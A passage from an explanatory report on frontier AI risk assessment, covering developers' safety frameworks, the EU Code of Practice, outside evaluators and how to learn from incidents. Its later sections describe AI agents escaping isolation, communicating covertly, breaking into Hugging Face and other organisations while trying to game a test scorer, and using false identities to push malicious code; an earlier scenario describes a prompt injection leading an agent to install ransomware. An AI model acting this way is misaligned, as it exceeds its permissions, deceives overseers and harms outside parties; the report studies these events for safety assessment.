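The scheme is plausible in OpenAI's sense, since the pathway is easy to describe. It is probably also net new, because although propaganda and targeted advertising existed in 2021, a patient, personal persuader for each of several million voters did not, at least at an affordable price. The risk is harder to measure. Researchers can test how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but OpenAI wants a test that closely tracks severe harm, and a shift of a few points on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage.

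Severity is a problem for the same reason. A stolen referendum meets OpenAI's definition only if it leads to something else, such as a war or an economic collapse. The harm is also not clearly instantaneous or irremediable. Opinions shift over months, opponents can respond, and voters can change their minds. But a country may be unable to reverse the result of a vote, and it will not try if nobody discovers the campaign.

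OpenAI tracked persuasion under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, but the 2025 version includes it in neither the Tracked nor the Research Categories. The closest the 2025 version comes is mentioning social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as one step in an attack that a model carries out alone. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the "instantaneous or irremediable" test is the only technical explanation for the exclusion, and traces that test to Meta. Severity also looks like a possible explanation, because OpenAI measures it only by casualties and money.

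The referendum scheme clearly falls within the Code's scope. Harmful manipulation includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and damage to democratic processes counts even if nobody dies. The developer must also define at least one measurable tier of risk that its model has not yet reached. It may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't fit, but not for the four fixed risks.

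The Code and OpenAI both require manipulation to be measurable, but at different points. OpenAI requires a measure before it will track a risk, while the Code includes manipulation first and leaves the developer to find a measure, which might be a poor one. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework doesn't track it.

Better evidence on persuasion could change some of this. Suppose an experiment measured both the opinions people reported and whether they gave money to a cause, and found that AI systems persuade people more effectively than skilled humans do. That would weaken any claim that persuasion can't be measured. It would also support the view that the risk is net new, since skilled human persuaders are scarce and expensive.

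The experiment would provide much less evidence on the other criteria. An effect on donations is weak evidence of an effect on an election, where the other side may use the same systems and any effect has to last until polling day. The experiment also would not show whether a society could repair the damage afterwards. OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, so better evidence on two of them would not change the exclusion. By contrast, the experiment would be useful immediately under the Code, because the developer could use it to inform its scenarios and choose a human baseline for its tests.

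### Risks without a test

Measurability deserves more suspicion than the other criteria because it depends partly on the people studying a risk, whereas plausibility and severity are facts about the risk itself. If two risks are equally likely and equally bad, but chemists have written test questions for one and nobody has yet worked out how to test for the other, only the first gets tracked. Testers then improve the questions with each new model, so the knowledge gap grows. After a few years, the untested risk can look less serious simply because less is known about it.

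OpenAI would presumably defend this on practical grounds, since its safeguards take effect when a model crosses a threshold, and they never will if no test can detect the crossing. The wording is also fairly mild, as OpenAI only has to be able to construct a test. It promises to work on threat models and measurement for capabilities it can't yet measure rigorously, and to share summaries where feasible. An internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can recommend changes.

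This arrangement is reasonable for risks that get onto the research list, but persuasion did not. Research also doesn't protect anyone while it is under way, and a model could go through several releases while people are still designing the test.

The framework takes a better approach in its entry on sandbagging, which says OpenAI may use a conservative upper bound on a model's result if it can't get the model to show its real ability. Assessors could treat an unmeasured risk the same way, assuming as much capability as the related evidence allows until somebody builds a test. Doing this for every conceivable danger would stop all releases, so assessors would need some other evidence that a danger is real, such as incidents, published experiments or the judgement of specialists. The Code already allows estimates of this kind, since developers may describe a risk in words where they have no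 numbers.

### Risks that nobody has listed

Both methods produce a taxonomy, a scheme of named categories, and a tidy one can look more complete than it is. The last of the Code's five types, risks to society as a whole, covers every large harm but is too broad to help an assessor decide where to look. Narrow categories such as cyber offence do help with that, but they leave gaps. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, fell between the categories of internal and external use.

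A developer can track the right category of risk and still miss the right scenario. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but its monitoring was not running on the model involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Checking OpenAI's list for missing categories would not have found this problem.

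Categories can also separate abilities that are dangerous in combination. Suppose a model is only fairly good at hacking and impersonation. It could phone a company's help desk, talk an employee into resetting a password, and then need only simple tools to get in. Two teams that each test one ability could both report that the model is below their threshold. OpenAI's framework covers one such combination, in which hacking skill and the ability to act alone for long periods let a model get past OpenAI's own monitoring.

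Developers need a way to find dangers they have not already listed, but few have one in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

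Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%. For risk identification alone, the median was 16%, and combining the best practices would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories and don't define a process for detecting new threats. This criterion centres on open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave but have no fixed list of things to look for.

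The scores measure companies' commitments rather than their practice, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company may do more or less to find unknown risks than it has committed to. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the co-authors, Campos, had helped write the scheme it was based on, so a different group might have produced different percentages. These limitations don't easily explain why most of the industry scored near zero on something as basic as looking for unknown risks. The frameworks may have changed since December 2025, and OpenAI's is changing now.

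California's SB 53 may discourage developers from firmly committing to search for unknown dangers. It requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a firm commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only the routes to harm it lists, so a developer can satisfy that part of the law without searching for others.

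### Present harms

AI already contributes to fraud, unfair decisions about jobs or credit, and sexual images made without consent, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened. Critics of the focus on catastrophe argue that safety teams, legislators and journalists have limited time, and that working on a hypothetical pandemic leaves less of it for existing victims. In their view, high harm thresholds make the problem worse by giving a company an official reason to leave ordinary harms out of its most serious process. The focus can also be convenient for a developer, since a future danger may require few changes to products on sale today.

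The usual reply is that different harms need different procedures. Regulators can respond to the first cases of a new fraud and improve the rules as they learn, but after a catastrophe it is too late to learn. In a note to its definition of severe harm, OpenAI explains that its other safety work covers many lesser risks, and that it sets a high threshold here to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size. Some work, such as detecting misuse or keeping records of incidents, helps with both lesser and catastrophic harms.

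The reply justifies a separate process for catastrophes, but it doesn't show that the process for other harms is adequate. A risk removed from the Preparedness Framework, as persuasion was, loses its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, and outsiders may find it hard to tell what has replaced them. The Code handles this somewhat better by including discrimination, privacy and mental health in the same search as major accidents, although a developer can still conclude that these harms are not systemic. It would be easier to tell whether catastrophe work takes staff and money away from work on present harms if SB 53's transparency reports had to show how a developer divides them.

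## Who is affected, and who has a say?

The people a catastrophe would hurt rarely help choose which harms a developer assesses. Standards bodies call nearly everyone concerned a "stakeholder", including both patients and shareholders. It helps to separate four roles: suffering the harm, creating or reducing the risk, having information needed for the assessment, and deciding how much risk is acceptable. One person can have several roles.

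Suppose a small IT firm uses a coding agent built on a licensed model to maintain a regional hospital's records. An attacker plants instructions on a web page, the agent reads them and installs ransomware, and the hospital loses access to its records for several days.

| Group | Could suffer harm | Can create or reduce the risk | Knows | Decides on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Yes, including death | Hardly | What a delay in treatment does to them | No |
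| Nurses and doctors | Yes | A little, by working on paper | How long a ward can manage without records | No |
| Hospital managers | Yes, in money and legal claims | Yes, through backups and contracts | Which systems the hospital can't do without | For the hospital |
| IT firm | Yes, in money | Yes, through the agent's permissions | How the agent connects to the records | For its own use of the agent |
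| Model developer | Yes, in money and reputation | Yes, through training and safeguards | How the model behaved in tests | For the release |
| Regulator | No | Yes, through rules and enforcement | What went wrong at other firms | Only where the law sets a limit |

The patients have the most to lose but no say in the decisions. They never used the agent or accepted its terms, and the developer may not know their hospital exists. Hugging Face was also a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

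The table also shows why a developer might want to consult people outside its own team. Its assessors might assume that a hospital can work on paper for two days. A ward nurse could tell them that after one night nobody is sure which drugs each patient has had, a problem that no test of the model would reveal. That would raise the estimate of severity and suggest an inexpensive safeguard, an offline copy of the medication charts.

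### What standards and the Code ask for

According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 23894 lists many stakeholders, from suppliers and end users to affected communities and society at large. IEEE 7010 (2020), a standard on how AI affects human well-being, requires assessors to identify the groups a system affects, both directly and indirectly. For self-driving cars, its examples include pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The standard also encourages assessors to consult stakeholders before setting objectives.

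The developer of a general-purpose model often can't tell which groups its customers' products will reach, whereas assessors of a self-driving car can work out who is on the streets where it drives.

The EU Code of Practice makes it optional for developers to consult the people affected. Samwald and colleagues suggest public interviews and consultations, and mention vulnerable groups in particular. Frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders is one of the Code's eleven example methods for monitoring a model after release. A developer that never speaks to a member of the public can still comply if its other methods are adequate. It must say whether outside input, including from governments, influences its decision to proceed, but on a plain reading it can answer that none does.

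Consultation could still have a real effect under the Code, because developers must consider model-independent information when they list candidate risks. A worry that patients raised in an interview could become a risk the developer has to assess.

It is unclear whether involving affected people has ever changed the scope of a frontier assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving them remain limited or little used. They cite evidence that engagement leads to problem definitions that are fairer and better suited to the setting, but they name no frontier assessment whose scope changed as a result. They also list turning consultation into concrete action as an open problem. The argument for participation in this field therefore rests more on examples like the nurse's than on documented results.

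Participation also suits some questions better than others. The nurse knows what happens when the records disappear, but not how often an agent obeys planted instructions. A pandemic would affect nearly everyone, so there is no distinct community to invite.

### Why developers usually set the scope

A developer has the model, the training data, the test results and the usage logs, and it may have other models that outsiders don't know about. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of a biological weapons test might help somebody build the weapon, and competitors could use details of how a model was trained. But the developer also writes its own framework and chooses its own scenarios, and outsiders can't object to omissions they don't know about. For example, people who read Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had little chance of noticing that it left out the contractor platforms.

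The Code does little to inform the public. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports. They must do so only if a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office receives the full documents, but the patients in the example would probably see none of them.

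### Who checks the developer?

Outside evaluators can narrow this gap, depending on who chooses and pays them, what they can see and what they may publish. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues cite, developers chose and paid the assessors in many early audits that were presented as external, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Proposed remedies include public or pooled funding, and a list of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates.

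The terms of outside review have changed for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the release. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it could read the unredacted text, send the company written questions and interview key employees, though all of this evidence came from Anthropic.

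Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and tokens. Companies therefore can't put pressure on METR by withholding fees, but they can still withhold access.

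Outsiders find problems that a developer's own staff have missed. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, involving an employee of Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

Government bodies also test AI systems, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent. The centre first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. The companies had agreed to all these tests, so the results are weak evidence of what evaluators would find at companies that haven't agreed to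 testing.

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model, but signatories appoint these evaluators themselves. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories may also go without outside evaluators if they search early and find nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

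Samwald and colleagues say adequate access can include the model's internal computations, and they consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. They report that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which makes their results less reliable.

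Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer saw the questions in a private test, it could train the model on them, and the score would mean little. The Code therefore forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests without the evaluators' permission.

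Under the Code, if evaluators test a model that is already on the market and follow certain conditions, the developer may not retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code's appendix on evaluations before release has no matching rule, although findings at that stage could most affect the decision whether to release the model.

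Illinois's SB 315 will add annual audits from 2028. Because the law requires the audits, auditors won't depend on a company's goodwill, but a year is a long time between audits when developers update models within months.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, and can study training and question staff as well as test the finished model. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that these promises did not settle who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. The voluntary White House accord later that month also encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or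 evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against significant commercial ties of this kind in an open letter. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic itself wants evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has an incentive to please Anthropic as a customer.

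The terms for METR are much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

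Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. An independent opinion would be especially valuable here because Anthropic has doubts about its own judgement on Mythos 5. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

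At OpenAI the pledge has led to narrower arrangements. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will publish two reports, but can use what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

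Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of the projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also say the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. According to CNBC, two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers have a grievance, but one of them saw some of the negotiations from inside.

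In terms of the four roles, embedded evaluators gain knowledge but no power to decide. METR could publish a finding that a risk is too high, and Anthropic could release the model anyway.

### Who may decide what risk is acceptable?

In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers set their own limits. The Code allows this if they justify the limits and include a safety margin. CSET thinks that fixing the criteria in advance offers some protection, because developers can't then quietly relax them just before a release. Developers can still revise the framework if they record how and why, and CSET warns that commercial interests could make them less cautious.

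Some people would leave the limit to specialists, for good reasons. Few people have a feel for the difference between a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and public fear tends to follow the news. Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, so a public debate couldn't include it. A limit that changed after each scandal could also block useful models while allowing worse risks that the public hasn't heard of. Specialists can apply the same standard to every model and revise it as they learn.

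The argument for a public decision is that expertise in measuring a risk doesn't settle who should bear it. Suppose a model's medical uses save 50 lives a year, but it also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. That risk amounts to 10 expected deaths a year, so releasing the model saves 40 lives a year on balance. A specialist can check each of these numbers, but knowing chemistry or computer science isn't enough to judge whether the release is fair. Most of the people who would die in the disaster are not the patients whom the model saves, nobody asked them, and the developer earns money from the release.

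Deciding which public should have a say is harder. A Californian company can release a model that harms people in Kenya, who have no vote in California. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input and for panels that represent several groups, but choosing a panel's members raises the same difficulty. Courts are another route. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over alleged losses of control, but a lawsuit usually comes after the event.

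The public seems to have the stronger claim to set the risk limit, and specialists to judge whether a model meets it. Aviation divides the work roughly this way, but the division is less clear for AI because the risk estimates are so poor. Suppose the public limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and competent specialists put the risk anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The model then passes or fails depending on whose estimate the developer uses. If a public body sets the limit but lets the developer choose the estimate, the developer makes most of the decision.

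## What do incidents and near misses show?

Three years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence for choosing between a specialist who puts the yearly chance of one at 1 in 1,000 and another who puts it at 1 in a million. Three such years had a 99.7% chance of happening if the first specialist is right and a 99.9997% chance if the second is, so they favour the second by a factor of only about 1.003. Assessors can learn more from smaller events, which can show that a step towards catastrophe is possible, and sometimes how often it happens, provided that somebody noticed and recorded them.

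### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database dates from 2020 and accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors collect reports, mostly news articles, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. They group reports of the same event under one entry, which makes the database useful for finding out what kinds of harm have happened.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automates much of this work. It starts from press articles, and an AI system writes the summary and explains the classification. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure in July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which came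 about a month later, covers the same three break-ins. One entry classifies the harm as reputational and a matter of human or fundamental rights, and the other as reputational and economic. The number of events is two if counted by entries, three if counted by victims, and six if counted by the test runs involved.

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have detected. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* covers one of these, in which Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations from September 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. Much of the evidence of the AI's role was in Anthropic's own logs, so journalists would have struggled to discover that role, and outsiders can't easily check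 the account. Misuse reports also leave out any misuse that developers didn't detect.

Usage data can supply the total number of requests, which the other records lack. A database might list 40 cases of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but only the developer can find out whether people asked for such advice a thousand or ten million times. The logs may also show people repeatedly trying to get past a filter before anyone succeeds. But a developer has no logs from copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, and a careful offender can spread a project over several accounts. Misuse in the logs can also go unnoticed until someone checks them. Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations for misuse only after its biological weapons filters had been off for about eleven months.

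### What the law makes developers report

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

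These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. For example, a Claude model broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find out until August.

The duties also depend mostly on actual harm, which leaves out many near misses. Most of California's reportable incidents involve death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the attack, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

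Older laws can reveal cases that AI developers never see. EU data-protection law generally requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data it holds to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, whatever tool the intruder used. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case that Spain's data-protection agency is investigating, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data.

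### How the records mislead

A record based on press reports depends on what editors find interesting. An AI agent breaking into a company makes headlines the first time but may not the fortieth. Slightly unfair decisions on thousands of loans may never be reported. Changes in press attention can also look like changes in danger. Suppose 50 incidents happen in each of two years, and journalists cover 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second. The record grows from 5 incidents to 15 although the danger hasn't increased.

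When disclosure is voluntary, the most open companies look the worst. A developer that searches millions of transcripts and publishes four break-ins appears to have a worse record than one that never looked. Much of the detailed evidence on agents in 2026 comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The smaller amount of evidence about other developers' agents doesn't show that those agents behaved well.

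The disclosures that do appear are often late and incomplete. Manifold Security, an AI-focused cybersecurity company, has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, but the missing details make it harder to judge whether a new model would do the same thing.

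### What an empty record proves

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability $p$ every year, and the years are independent. The chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run of quiet years became surprising, where "surprising" conventionally means a chance below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

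| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 63% is an upper bound on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, not an estimate of it. Three years without a catastrophe are too few to rule out a chance that high. For longer records of $n$ years, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe.

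Counting tasks instead of years gives a larger sample. If an agent completes 100,000 tasks without a serious event, the upper bound on the event rate is about 3 in 100,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that would mean up to 300 serious events a day. The bound also applies only to tasks like those counted, so 100,000 spreadsheet tasks provide little evidence about what happens when an agent gets access to a power station.

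Even a century without a catastrophe would support the 3% bound only if conditions stayed the same. For AI they don't, because the models become more capable and more people connect them to more things. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The chance of getting through the first three years without one is then 99.3%. By the tenth year the yearly chance is 51%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe between the fourth year and the tenth is about 72%. An assessor who looked only at the first three years could not distinguish this case from one in which the yearly chance stays at 0.1%.

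A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but smaller events, such as break-ins by agents, can go unnoticed. If people detect only half of the events, 100 years without a report gives an upper bound of about 6% a year instead of 3%. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is better evidence than a lack of reports from an organisation that never searched. But Anthropic's first scan missed the January break-in, so one clean scan doesn't show that no break-ins occurred.

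### Near misses as evidence

Engineers study near misses because they are much more common than disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a programme for this since 1979. Its analysts take an event at a plant, such as the failure of a backup generator, and estimate the probability that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core. They treat the event as a *precursor*, an early part of a chain that could have ended in disaster. The same reasoning can be applied to AI:

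$$\text{catastrophes per year} \approx \text{precursors per year} \times \text{chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe}$$

Suppose agents break out of tests and into other organisations' systems four times a year. The expected rate of catastrophe is 0.04 a year if 1 in 100 such events would become one, but 0.00004 if only 1 in 100,000 would. Better incident records improve only the estimate of how often these events happen. The share that would become catastrophes depends on how often the remaining safeguards fail, which is mostly unknown for AI.

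People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the dates. On 12 May an agent in training left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to be working separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. The security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been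 communicating. OpenAI then resumed its tests of hacking ability. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them.

By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an internal security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity.

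The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. About 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

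OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the attack's height, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on their message board took part. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few agents refused to join.

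These figures don't give a usable rate, because the agents recruited one another. Those that attacked were a few per cent or less of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started, but without the message board perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face. For estimating likelihood, this is closer to one event than to 700. The incident does show that current agents can get out of an environment meant to isolate them, coordinate in their hundreds, and break into another company over several days without their developer noticing. Scenarios that include those steps no longer need an argument that they are possible.

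The investigation leaves out some of the most important questions for assessing catastrophic risk. OpenAI chose the period it covered, and the agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to cover the second of these questions, and acknowledges that they could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. They didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule it out.

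### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's production data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

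Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but it would be wrong to use that as the probability that a model attacks a real target. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation. The count also doesn't show how many runs had both an open connection and a task that led towards real systems. Among those runs, the rate could be far higher.

Anthropic's count changed within weeks. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that its first search had missed and that included the January break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. By September, Anthropic knew of four incidents in seven runs. All the break-ins had happened before the review began, so recorded incidents rose suddenly that summer partly because people were looking for them, and we can't tell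 from that rise how fast the underlying rate was rising.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had described the real systems as part of the exercise. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models said. It re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the environment was real, and the model still took offensive actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

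An assessor needs to know which explanation is right. If the open connection was the only cause, closing it would remove most of the risk. If the models are also reckless, the next gap in their isolation could lead to another attack, and nobody knows where that gap will be.

### AISI's 122 runs

The clearest sample comes from AISI's *Incident Report*, because it gives the number of runs for each of the two models involved in the incidents. The report covers a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it thought harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

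Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
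| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The runs were not independent, however. One agent left behind accounts, files and instructions, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how each run influenced the others.

AISI found other causes in its own set-up. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The 8% applies to this exercise with these models and settings, and a different exercise could have produced 0% or 40%.

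### From tests to ordinary use

All three organisations had turned off safeguards that customers normally get, to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and had told the models to attack something. Neither condition applies when a customer asks for help with a task such as a tax return. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

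After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. But the number of uses grows as well. If AISI's 8% fell to 0.08%, a company would still expect eight such runs in every 10,000 exercises of that kind.

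Test conditions resemble criminal misuse more than ordinary use, because criminals also tell a model to attack and try to remove its safeguards, which they can usually do with an open-weight model. The 2026 tests may therefore be a fair guide to what the models would do in criminals' hands, though not to how often criminals would try. Developers' internal use falls between criminal misuse and ordinary use, since agents there may have fewer safeguards than customers' agents and access to more valuable systems.

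At least one case involved a public service. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes an agent that reached non-public files on a portal for health statistics. Nobody found patient records among them.

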